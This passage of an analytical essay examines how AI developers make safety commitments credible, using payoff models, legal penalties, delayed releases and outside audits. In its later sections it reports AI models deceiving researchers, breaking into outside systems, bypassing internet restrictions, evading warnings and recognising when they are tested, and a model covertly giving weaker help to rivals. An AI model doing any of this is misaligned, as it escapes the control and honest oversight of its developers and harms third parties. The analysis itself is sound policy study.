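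Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the pledge to pause if safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published safety goals and regular risk reports.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that it would help nobody for the company to stop training models while its competitors pressed ahead. This reason is coherent, because slowing alone is the worst outcome in both payoff tables for two developers. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, wrote that the old policy had created pressure to judge that models fell below the thresholds, because crossing one could trigger a pause. On his account, a heavy penalty for breaking the rule had made it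 tempting to reinterpret the evidence.

Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, worried that without sharp thresholds, danger could increase gradually without setting off an alarm. Karnofsky's point helps explain the change but does not fully answer this concern. Anthropic could also have reduced the temptation by letting outsiders decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. A critic can also object that Anthropic gave up the pledge in exactly the situation it was meant for, since a promise to pause is only needed when competitors make pausing a disadvantage.

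Anthropic evidently expected the penalty for rewriting the pledge to be smaller than what it would lose by remaining bound by it. The pledge was therefore not an effective tied-hands commitment, at least against a competitive race. The revision is weaker evidence about the company's character. An indifferent company could have left the pledge in place and quietly reinterpreted it, which might have attracted less criticism than publicly withdrawing it. But a company that was tired of the constraint could also have done what Anthropic did.

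OpenAI wrote an exception into the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, allowing it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI would have to first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

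OpenAI argues that holding back a dangerous capability does less good once people can get it elsewhere. The main objection is that the clause ties OpenAI's safeguards to the conduct of its least careful competitor. OpenAI also decides whether the conditions are met. If several companies adopted such clauses, one reckless release could lead all of them to loosen their rules, and each could truthfully say it had kept to its policy.

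A promise with an announced exception is less embarrassing to abandon, so *m* is smaller, but it is also easier for observers to interpret. Anyone who reads OpenAI's clause knows not to rely on the safeguards after a rival's release, whereas anyone who relied on Anthropic's 2023 pledge had to guess whether Anthropic would keep it under competition.

### Sanctions in a simulated AI race

Both companies' exceptions respond to the fear of being careful while rivals are not. Rivals could reduce that fear by promising each other to be careful and agreeing to be punished if they break the promise. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies this arrangement in a simulated race.

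Two developers compete for a prize of 10,000 that takes about 100 steps to reach. A careful developer pays a small cost for precautions at every step and moves at speed 1. A reckless one skips the precautions and moves at speed 1.5, but it may suffer a disaster that wipes out its gains. Each developer's payoff per step is its share of the prize divided by the time needed to win it. Two careful developers get 50 each. If no disaster strikes, a reckless developer gets 150 against a careful one, which gets none of the prize, and two reckless developers get 75 each.

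Suppose that the chance of disaster is 60%. The expected payoffs are then as follows, leaving out the small costs and earnings along the way:

| | B is careful | B is reckless |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 50, 50 | 0, 60 |
| **A is reckless** | 60, 0 | 30, 30 |

At this speed, when the chance of disaster in the model is between about 33% and 78%, each developer does better by being reckless whatever the other does, yet both would prefer to be careful together. Below that range the two developers are better off taking the risk, and above it they learn to be careful without any agreement.

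Han and colleagues then let developers promise to be careful before the race starts. The promise takes effect only if both make it, and breaking it reduces the cheater's speed in later steps. If the reduction is 1, a cheater's speed drops from 1.5 to 0.5 and it falls behind its careful rival, so cheating no longer wins the race. A developer that refuses to promise faces no punishment, but rivals that would have been careful under an agreement then skip their precautions too.

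In a simulated population of 100 developers that copied successful strategies, punishing those that broke their promises worked in much of the range where individual and collective interests conflict. Developers that promised, complied and punished violators became the most common type there. At lower levels of risk, developers that openly refused to promise did best.

Punishment was less effective when it greatly slowed the developer imposing it. A developer that loses 0.3 of its own speed by punishing a cheat still moves at 0.7, faster than the cheat. One that loses 1 stops completely, and some cheats survived in simulations with that loss. An outside institution can punish without slowing itself down, which is one argument for having a regulator do it.

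Unlike in Patell and Guest's game, developers in the simulation can refuse to promise without penalty. Reckless developers therefore have less reason to pretend to be careful, and many identify themselves by refusing. Han and colleagues regard this as a benefit, because careful developers learn whom they are dealing with.

The results depend on two assumptions that favor promises, that developers always find out when a rival has cheated and that punishment follows automatically. In the model, a disaster destroys only the reckless developer's own gains and does not harm the public. The finding that taking risks can be best for everyone therefore applies only to the developers in the race.

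### Fines for breaking a company's own rules

In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compared six ways of governing AI and judged companies' voluntary commitments the weakest in institutional design, even though they are what governs the most capable systems in practice. Some legislatures have begun to attach legal penalties to these commitments.

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies its main duties to developers that have trained very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and avoid materially false statements about how they are following it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law does not specify how safe a model must be, so the penalties mostly enforce what the company has written. Illinois's SB 315 also concerns developers' own frameworks.

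SB 53 makes it more expensive for a company to break its framework, but the company can still make material changes if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore did not prevent Anthropic from replacing its Responsible Scaling Policy less than two months after SB 53 took effect. Anthropic had also published a separate framework in December 2025 to comply with the California law, and it described the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Fining companies for departing from their published text also gives them a reason to publish less demanding text, much as leaders who fear audience costs make vaguer threats.

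Under the European Union's AI Act, a company's duties depend less on its own wording. Since August 2025, the Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Developers that sign the accompanying code of practice also agree to write and follow a safety framework, and the European Commission takes commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. A company that weakened its framework would still have to meet the duties in the Act. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Act gave the Commission power to impose fines from August 2, 2026.

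Suppose that a company earns $20 billion a year and that a new model would add $2 billion a year, or about $38 million a week, but the company must delay the model to keep a promise. The maximum European fine for breaking the promise would be $600 million, about what the company would lose by delaying the model for 16 weeks. If the company thought it had a 50% chance of being caught and fined, the threat would justify a delay of about 8 weeks. A single California fine of $1 million would equal the loss from a little over four hours of delay.

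Judging by these figures, the European penalty could make a reckless company accept a short delay but not abandon a valuable model. The figures exclude the reputational damage of an official finding. Customers who cannot judge a technical dispute about safeguards can understand a fine, so a small penalty may harm a company by more than its amount. California can also seek a separate fine for each violation.

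### How the EU postponed its own rules

Governments can also rewrite their commitments. The AI Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, were due to apply from August 2, 2026, and a year later for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reported that an amending law moved these dates to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028. The amendment entered into force on July 27, six days before the first deadline.

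The Commission had argued that the technical standards that companies needed to comply were not ready. That is a reasonable ground for delay, since it is hard to follow a rule before its details are settled. But the delay also rewarded companies that had not prepared and gave no advantage to those that had spent money to meet the original deadline. Next time, a company might sensibly wait to see whether the EU enforces its deadline. The credibility of a legal penalty depends partly on whether the government has kept to earlier deadlines.

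The amendment loosened the law but also banned AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2, 2026. A law is harder to rewrite than a company policy. The Commission proposed the changes in November 2025, and the European Parliament and the member states had to agree to them, which took about eight months of public argument. Anthropic's board could approve a new policy on its own.

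### What support for binding rules reveals

A company that supports a binding rule is asking the government to raise the penalty for its own misconduct. The strength of this signal depends on how much the company would lose under the rule. In both payoff tables for two developers, a rule that binds them both would benefit even a developer that would race ahead if its rival slowed down.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, before the governor signed it, and said the bill would formalize practices that Anthropic and other leading developers already followed, so it gave up little by endorsing the bill. If, for example, 80% of careful companies in Anthropic's position would endorse such a bill and 60% of reckless ones would too, the endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 1.33 and would raise an observer's confidence that the company is careful from 50% to about 57%. The law itself may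 matter more than who supported it, since its penalties apply to careful and reckless companies alike.

Support for a more demanding bill can reveal more about a company's commitment. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, which would have let the attorney general sue developers whose failure to take reasonable care led to catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments and, after legislators made some of them, told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed the bill. Anthropic's letter was somewhat better evidence than its endorsement of SB 53, because liability under SB 1047 would not have depended on the company's own wording. But Anthropic had first helped weaken the bill, and its endorsement was qualified.

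Companies may also support regulation in general while resisting particular rules. In August 2025 OpenAI urged California to treat developers as compliant with the state's requirements if they had signed the EU's code or a testing agreement with the federal government. A company could make this request either to avoid duplicate paperwork or to replace a strict rule with a looser one. Observers would learn more from a company's position on a specific bill, including its penalties, than from the company's general support for regulation.

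The most informative request a company could make would be for a rule that made its own framework harder to weaken, such as one requiring a regulator's consent or a year's notice. The company would be giving up the option to weaken its framework freely, which Anthropic used in February 2026. A company that expected to need that option would have a strong reason not to ask.

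## Costs paid in advance: delayed releases and lost revenue

A company can weaken its safety framework before the penalty for breaking it applies, but it can't undo a loss it has already taken. If it finishes a model in April and starts selling it in June, it has lost two months of sales whatever it does next. Fearon called this kind of loss a sunk cost. Observers can treat it as evidence that the company is careful if a less careful one would have refused to accept the loss.

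A company may also delay a release because it lacks the chips to run the new model for customers, fears lawsuits over it, or wants the publicity that comes with calling a product too dangerous to sell.

### The withholding condition

Let *L* be the profit a company loses by withholding a model, *s* the value it places on the harm it avoids, and *B* the goodwill it gains among customers, recruits and regulators. On balance, withholding costs the company *L* − *s*, so it withholds the model when

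*L* − *s* ≤ *B*

Suppose that *L* is 10 for every company, and that *s* is 8 for a careful company and 1 for a careless one. Withholding then costs the careful company 2 and the careless one 9, and their choices depend on the goodwill available:

| Goodwill (*B*) | Careful company | Careless company | What observers learn about type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases | Releases | Nothing |
| 4 | Withholds | Releases | Which company is careful |
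| 12 | Withholds | Withholds | Nothing |

When goodwill is at least 2 but less than 9, only the careful company holds back its model, so observers can tell the two companies apart. Enough praise for restraint persuades the careless company to hold back too, which removes that distinction. People who mainly want dangerous models kept off the market may not mind, since both companies hold theirs back when goodwill is 12.

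The size of the loss also matters. If goodwill stays at 4, the careful company will accept a loss of up to 12 and the careless one a loss of up to 5. Both would accept a loss of 3, so accepting it would not distinguish them. Neither would accept a loss of 15, so a company that releases a very profitable model is not necessarily careless.

Losses also grow with the company. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* puts Anthropic's value at around $4 billion in September 2023, when the company promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind. Fortune (2026) put it at $965 billion in June 2026. A company with unchanged values could have withheld a model in 2023 and released a similar one in 2026, because *L* had outgrown *s* and *B*.

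Other reasons for a delay change the terms of the condition. A dangerous model can lead to lawsuits, repair bills and official investigations, which even a careless company wants to avoid. If withholding the model saves the careless company 6 in these costs, its net cost falls from 9 to 3, and it withholds the model when the goodwill is worth 4. Publicity is another reason to delay, and it raises *B*.

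A shortage of chips lowers *L*. Suppose a company could earn $120 million a month from a new model, but all its chips are running older models that earn $100 million a month. It would have to withdraw the older models to release the new one, so withholding the new model costs it $20 million a month, not $120 million.

For a purely commercial company, *s* is zero. To judge a real case, observers can ask whether savings and goodwill alone would have covered the loss for such a company. They should use the loss the real company expected when it decided, which may differ greatly from the loss it later suffered.

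### When the reckless gain most from being trusted

Goodwill may be worth more to the careless company than to the careful one, though so far this section has assumed it is worth the same to both. If a regulator stops inspecting a company it trusts, either company saves some paperwork, but the careless one can also cut corners.

Let *V* be this extra gain from abusing trust. With a loss of 10 and goodwill of 4, the careless company now withholds if 10 − 1 is at most 4 + *V*, so a *V* of 5 is enough. Once *V* reaches 7, the most the careless company will accept losing rises from 5 to 12. It will then accept any loss that the careful company would, so no loss can show that a company is careful.

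Patell and Guest conclude that a state expecting to gain overwhelming power from AI cannot prove its restraint by paying a cost in advance. In their game, an aggressive state will pay more than a restrained one to avoid a war. This result holds even if restraint itself hurts the aggressive state, because the payment is gone whatever the state does later. Payments spread over time fail for the same reason. A penalty for broken promises, however, does separate the two types when restraint hurts the aggressive state.

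They do see one indirect use for sunk costs. The public may punish a leader more for breaking a promise if the leader had spent heavily on it. Investors who accepted a delay for safety might likewise be angrier if the company later released the model without the safeguards.

The argument is weaker for most companies than for a state on the verge of dominance, because a delay that brings a month of favorable headlines creates little trust to abuse. The argument is stronger if a company's reputation for caution might persuade legislators to let it regulate itself. A sacrifice is therefore less convincing when the company making it is also asking for lighter supervision.

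### Claude before ChatGPT

Anthropic had an early version of its model Claude in 2022, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, but did not release it. Amodei said on a podcast in February 2026 that Anthropic had feared starting an arms race that would leave too little time to build such systems safely. He called the delay "very commercially expensive" and said Anthropic had probably lost the lead in consumer AI because of it, according to NDTV. Claude went on sale in March 2023.

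In its 2023 brief, CSET used Anthropic's delayed release as an example of private-sector signaling. It classed the lost revenue as an installment cost because the losses would come later and Anthropic could not offset them. CSET contrasted the delay with the launch of ChatGPT, which it said had spurred rivals to cut corners.

Nobody has a reliable dollar figure for the revenue lost by delaying Claude. ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users by the autumn of 2026, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie un model de inteligență artificială low-cost*, but nobody can know what share of that market an earlier Claude would have won.

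The size of that market is also a poor guide to how much Anthropic thought it was giving up. In 2022 no company had shown that hundreds of millions of people would use a chatbot. If Anthropic expected a small loss, a company careless about safety might have waited too. Amodei said that a couple of other companies could also see how powerful these models were, and ChatGPT still came first, so holding back does not seem to have been unusual. Anthropic may also have had ordinary reasons to wait, such as an unfinished product or too few chips to serve the public.

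On the other hand, Anthropic could expect little goodwill from the delay, because few people outside the industry had heard of the company and the public gives little praise for withholding a model it has never seen. Anthropic also faced less risk of lawsuits than a company holding back a hacking tool. A purely commercial start-up would have had good reason to release first, if only to attract investors.

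Amodei also said that the world "probably" gained a few months from the delay. That effect doesn't show whether Anthropic's sacrifice was sincere or large, because a sincere sacrifice could have slowed nobody and a small one could have gained valuable time.

### Restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic gave selected organizations access through a program called Project Glasswing so that they could repair their systems before less careful developers had similar models.

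AllMind AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* put the number of organizations at about 50, including Google and Microsoft, and reported that Anthropic was donating $100 million in access credits. It also reported that the model produced a working exploit for the Firefox browser in 72% of attempts, compared with less than 1% for its predecessor.

Anthropic gave up general sales of Mythos, its best model, for about two months, until it released Fable 5, a version with added safeguards, on June 9. Amodei said that withholding Mythos had hurt the company commercially, but he is not a neutral source, and the loss may have been much smaller than two months of sales.

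One reason is the shortage of chips. Amodei said that Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth in a year, but revenue in the first quarter of 2026 grew at a rate that would multiply it about 80 times over a full year. A company in that position can sell nearly all its computing power without a new model. The credits may also have cost Anthropic less than $100 million, since their face value is based on the price of access, not the cost of providing it. Giving them away also introduced the model to some of the largest buyers of AI.

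Liability was another reason to restrict access to Mythos. Criminals with unrestricted access could have broken into many systems, and their victims and the government would have blamed Anthropic. Even a company that cared nothing about the victims would have wanted to prevent this.

Anthropic also benefited from the publicity, since claiming that a product is too powerful to sell is very effective advertising. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* sympathizes with cynics who see such announcements as marketing, though it calls Fable impressive and allows that the cautious rollout may have been justified.

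Other companies had begun to do the same. CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026) summarizes an April *Time* article on developers restricting their most capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind, over biology and cybersecurity risks. Perhaps all these developers are careful, or perhaps the savings and goodwill now offset the loss for all of them. Either way, restricting a dangerous model now does little to distinguish one large developer from another.

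Anthropic's caution in April may have been sincere even though it released Fable 5 in June. If the safeguards removed most of the danger, *s* had fallen, and a careful company would have released the model too. Stratechery reports that someone bypassed the safeguards shortly after the release, so Anthropic may have overestimated how well they worked.

The US government then ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. Anthropic could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30 (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). Anthropic lost revenue during this second absence from the market, but the loss is not evidence of its intentions because it had no choice.

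Anthropic also built a narrower restriction into Fable 5. At launch, the model was to give weaker help to people building competing AI models, without telling them. Anthropic presented this as a way to avoid speeding up less careful developers, and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. A purely commercial company would gladly adopt such a rule, since it sacrifices almost no revenue and hinders rivals. After criticism, Anthropic changed the policy to send these requests to a weaker model and tell the user.

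### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Department of Defense in July 2025, but they later failed to agree on how the department could use Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that its models would not power fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the department wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

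In February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and the government designated it a supply chain risk, but Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, did not back down. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had begun removing Claude from its work and could also bar contractors from using it on Pentagon projects.

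The contract alone was a small sacrifice. Even the full $200 million is about 0.02% of the $965 billion at which investors valued Anthropic four months later. A purely commercial company might have given up that much for the publicity, to keep engineers who would have resigned over autonomous weapons, or to avoid blame if a weapon running on its model killed the wrong people.

The designation cost Anthropic much more, though the amount is harder to estimate. It affected sales to defense contractors and could make other customers nervous about depending on a company in open conflict with the government. Anthropic may not have expected this when it first refused. Its decision to keep its limits after the designation, when it knew much more about the cost, is better evidence than the original refusal.

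Anthropic also sued. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, ruled for the company over a parallel designation. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), she found that officials had wanted to punish the company publicly for criticizing them and had no solid reason to expect it to sabotage its model. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case. The lawsuits do not weaken the signal much, because both a careful company and a commercial one would try to recover the business, and Anthropic could have tried to end the dispute by accepting the department's terms.

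Stratechery offers a less flattering explanation, that Anthropic wants the final say over how anyone uses its technology and that its leaders sincerely believe only they can be trusted with it. On this account, the sacrifice was real but reflected a desire for control as well as concern about harm. Observers who see only the refusal can't easily tell the two motives apart.

The case also covers only two uses of AI, surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic had been willing to work for the military, and its refusal shows how much it cares about these two issues. The refusal is weaker evidence that Anthropic would stop training a dangerous model, and in the same month the company dropped its pledge to do so.

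### OpenAI's training pauses

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's test models broke into another company's systems. Axios reported on August 18 in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had paused for two weeks some of the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. In this kind of training, a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28.

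A commercial company would probably have paused too. Further break-ins could have exposed OpenAI to lawsuits and criminal investigations, and a developer that can't contain its own models also has reason to worry about the security of its own systems. The cost was modest, as OpenAI launched its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in early September.

OpenAI paused again in September after further incidents. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), it stopped the training run in which the latest incident had occurred, then announced a pause in "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Inference with tool use means running a finished model that can act through other software, such as a web browser. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had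 additional safeguards.

Observers learn little from OpenAI stopping the affected run, because almost any company would do that. They learn more from it pausing all other training too, since a purely commercial company might not have. But the cost of that wider pause depends on how long it lasted, and OpenAI alone decided when its safeguards were good enough. OpenAI also kept launching products, releasing GPT-6.1 Sol within days.

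### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra and launching GPT-6.1 Sol

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but canceled the launch over safety concerns, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). The model was expected to be much better at working without human help, but in internal tests it did not always follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks.

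These faults would worry a purely commercial company too. Customers who give a model access to their email or accounts want it to stay within its instructions and accurately report what it did. A model that doesn't is defective, and one serious accident could cost more than the launch would earn. Mediafax noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering stock market listings, which makes an accident even more expensive.

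The launch of GPT-6.1 Sol further reduced the loss from withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* reported that Sol came close to GPT-6 Astra's performance at roughly one-fifth of the price. OpenAI could therefore offer customers a cheap new model alongside its existing flagship, and it gave up only the extra profit that GPT-6.1 Astra would have added. If its sales were worth 96 but would have been worth 100 with the shelved model, *L* was 4, and even the careless company in the earlier example would have withheld the model.

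OpenAI's own tests also suggest that it was not applying a zero-tolerance rule. GPT-6.1 Sol tried to get around warnings in 23.5% of tests, compared with 17.4% for Astra. A critic could conclude that OpenAI tolerates this behavior when the model is cheap enough to sell widely. But GPT-6 Sol, the model that GPT-6.1 Sol replaced, had tried in 64.4% of tests. A careful company could reasonably have launched the new model because it was safer than the one customers were already using.

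The decision is still some evidence, because OpenAI was in a price war with Anthropic and some companies would have released the better model with a warning and repaired it later. The planned listing does not clearly favor either reading. It might have made OpenAI especially tempted to announce a more capable flagship before selling shares, but it might also have made the company especially afraid of an accident.

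### Anthropic's paused training environments

Anthropic's models also broke into outside organizations' systems during tests in 2026. On August 31, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted cybersecurity evaluations by outside parties and paused reinforcement learning for several weeks in higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings where a model practices its tasks.

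Anthropic gave up some development time, but it paused only some of its training. The pause has the same commercial explanation as OpenAI's August pause. If Anthropic had let the break-ins continue, it would have faced legal trouble and lost the trust of the businesses that buy its models. It had more to lose than most companies because its reputation rests on safety.

### How hard the cases are to imitate

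The ranking below starts with the case that a purely commercial company would find hardest to imitate.

| Rank | Case | What the company gave up | Main commercial reasons to do the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anthropic keeps its limits on military use, from February 2026 | A contract worth up to $200 million, and other defense business | Publicity, keeping staff |
| 2 | Anthropic holds back Claude, 2022 | The chance to launch a chatbot first | Unfinished product, unproven market |
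| 3 | Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview, April to June 2026 | About two months of general sales | Liability, scarce chips, publicity |
| 4 | OpenAI pauses training of its top models, September 2026 | Development time, of uncertain length | Preventing further incidents |
| 5 | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | A planned October launch | Unreliable product, other models to sell |
| 6 | OpenAI pauses some training, August 2026 | Two weeks, and longer for its largest run | Liability, security |
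| 7 | Anthropic pauses higher-risk training environments, August 2026 | Several weeks of selected training | Liability, security |

The Pentagon dispute comes first because Anthropic's losses grew as it went on, and because the most powerful audience punished the company instead of responding with goodwill. Suppose that 40% of careful companies would have kept to the limits after the designation, but only 10% of purely commercial ones. That likelihood ratio of 4 would raise an observer's confidence that the company is careful from 50% to 80%. For the August pauses, plausible figures might be 95% and 85%, which would raise it from 50% to only about 53%. These percentages are guesses, but the two cases would still differ after fairly large changes to them.

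The 2022 delay's second place is the least certain ranking, because it relies heavily on Anthropic's own account of its motives and on a loss the company may not have foreseen. Mythos and OpenAI's September pause could easily swap places. Restricting Mythos cost Anthropic little if the company had no spare chips in April, and OpenAI's pause was a serious sacrifice if it lasted for months.

Anthropic holds the top three places in the table, but Stratechery's argument is a reason to discount all three. It holds that Anthropic's talent, mission and business all benefit from a reputation for safety. The same act of restraint may then earn Anthropic more goodwill than it would earn OpenAI, so a purely commercial company in Anthropic's position could imitate these acts more easily than the table implies. The discount is smallest for the Pentagon dispute, where restraint also lost Anthropic the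 government's goodwill.

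## Commitments that outsiders can check

Much of the evidence for those sacrifices comes from the companies that made them. A company can also break a promise without outsiders finding out, and then it avoids the penalty, however large.

Checking can help even without a penalty. In the coordination table, a developer will slow down once it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival is slowing too. Public statements barely raise that confidence, but a report from an inspector who had seen the rival's training records could. In the racing table, inspection would not be enough without a penalty or repeated dealings to make cheating unprofitable.

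### Why silence can be bad news

In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom asked what a seller will reveal about the quality of its product if buyers can verify whatever it tells them. The seller may withhold information, but it cannot lie.

Suppose each AI developer has a safety score between 0 and 100 that only it knows, and every score is equally likely. Each developer can prove its score for free and wants as much trust as possible. Regulators' trust in a developer equals its score if the developer proves it, and otherwise equals the average score they expect among silent developers.

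If no developer disclosed its score, regulators would assume a score of 50. Developers above 50 would then do better to prove their scores. Only developers below 50 would stay silent, so regulators would assume 25, and developers above 25 would prove their scores too. Regulators would next assume 12.5, and so on, until only a developer at 0 had nothing to gain by disclosing.

The argument works for any starting point. If all developers below some score *t* stay silent, regulators treat silence as *t*/2, and a developer just under *t* could nearly double its trust by proving its score. No *t* above zero can therefore last, and developers separate completely, although disclosure costs nothing and nobody punishes silence. Spence's applicants needed an expensive education to separate, because a less productive applicant could otherwise copy the message of a more productive one. Copying is impossible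 here because a developer at 30 cannot prove a score of 80.

The result depends on disclosure doing the developer no harm. Suppose a developer loses the equivalent of 20 points of trust by proving its score, because the evidence would also help its competitors. A developer with a score of 100 still gains by disclosing and ends up with 80. A developer with a score of 39 would end up with 19, so it does better by joining the silent group, whose average is 20. In general, every developer with a score below twice the loss stays silent, so nobody discloses once the loss reaches 50.

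This condition fails for AI developers. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage points out that disclosing the information needed to show that a system is harmless may compromise security, privacy or intellectual property. A company that withholds its training records may be hiding a safety problem or protecting a trade secret, so regulators can't treat its silence as an admission. Brundage suggests using neutral auditors who attest that a claim is true without sharing all the evidence. In the example, this would reduce what developers lose by disclosing, so fewer would have a reason to stay silent.

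Regulators must also know that a silent developer could have disclosed its score. If half of all developers had no way to prove their scores, perhaps because no qualified auditor was available, the same reasoning would lead regulators to estimate a silent developer's score at about 41. Any developer below 41 that could prove its score would then stay silent, and regulators couldn't tell it apart from those that had no proof. Until the autumn of 2026, an AI company could plausibly say that nobody could verify its safety work from the inside. That excuse is weaker now that Anthropic has given outsiders this kind of access, though there may still be too few skilled evaluators for every developer.

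Finally, developers must be unable to fake their proof. Suppose a model of average safety takes ten independent tests, each equally likely to give any score from 0 to 100. Its average score will be around 50, but its best will be about 91. A developer that publishes only the best score tells the truth but misleads anyone who does not know about the other nine. Choosing what an audit covers can have the same effect.

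A product may also behave differently when somebody is testing it. Brundage mentions the Volkswagen scandal, in which diesel cars contained software that recognized official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. AI models can do something similar without their developers intending it. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI systems, lists models' awareness that they are under evaluation as one of the limits of testing a finished model in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026).

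Even when the conditions hold, real audiences may be too trusting. In a laboratory experiment that Jin, Luca and Martin published in 2021, players who received no information did not suspect bad news enough, and players with poor results profited by saying nothing. A regulator or journalist can correct for this by asking a silent company whether it has the evidence and, if so, why it has not published it.

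### Four requirements

These conditions suggest that a promise should name an act someone can measure, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait, rather than use a vague phrase like "adequate time". It should also have a date, because otherwise the company can always reply that it has not finished yet.

Independent checkers should have access to the evidence. Apollo argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught the summer's attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on company procedures that outside testers can't see, such as whether monitoring covers every internal use of a model.

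Finally, the checker should publish the result, including what it could not examine, so that customers, rivals and legislators can respond.

The table applies these requirements to three commitments, with separate rows for Anthropic and OpenAI where they made the same one.

| Commitment | Measurable act | Date | Independent checker with access | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's computing power for alignment research, 2023 | Partly | Partly | No | No |
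| Anthropic's embedded evaluators, 2026 | Yes | No, but it began within five weeks | Mostly | Mostly |
| OpenAI's embedded evaluators, 2026 | Yes | No, and the first phase is narrower than the promise | Partly | Partly |
| White House accord, 2026 | Partly | Yes, since December 3 | Partly | No |

### OpenAI's 20% promise

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on superalignment, meaning methods for keeping AI systems under human control when they are much smarter than people. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of the company, were to lead it. The company said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

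The promise was harder to check than its percentage suggested, because outsiders did not know how much computing power OpenAI had secured. It also covered only what the company had secured by July 2023, though the company was growing fast. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, used 100 units in the following year and doubled its use every year after that. Over four years it would use 1,500 units. The promise would amount to 20 of them, or about 1.3%, whereas many readers probably took it to mean 20% of the total, or 300 units.

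Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team's computing budget never came close to 20%. That summer, after a group of senators asked about the promise, Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company.

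Altman presented this as the original commitment, but it differed in two ways. It appeared to cover all the company's computing power, not just what it had secured by a certain date, which made it more generous. It also counted all safety work, not just one line of research, which made it easier to meet. OpenAI decides what qualifies as safety work, so it could count any tests it runs on products before release.

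The strongest evidence of a breach is therefore testimony from former employees. It is fairly good evidence, since Leike led the team and criticized OpenAI under his own name. But OpenAI has never published the figures that would settle the dispute, and the four years do not end until July 2027. OpenAI could have avoided the problem by stating a number of chip-hours for each year and letting an accountant confirm it, which would have revealed little about how it trains its models.

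### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

In his September essay, Amodei asked each leading company to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would verify that the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and assess training as well as finished models. He called this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. Such access could help with the 14-day wait, because an evaluator inside Anthropic could see which research it was exempting.

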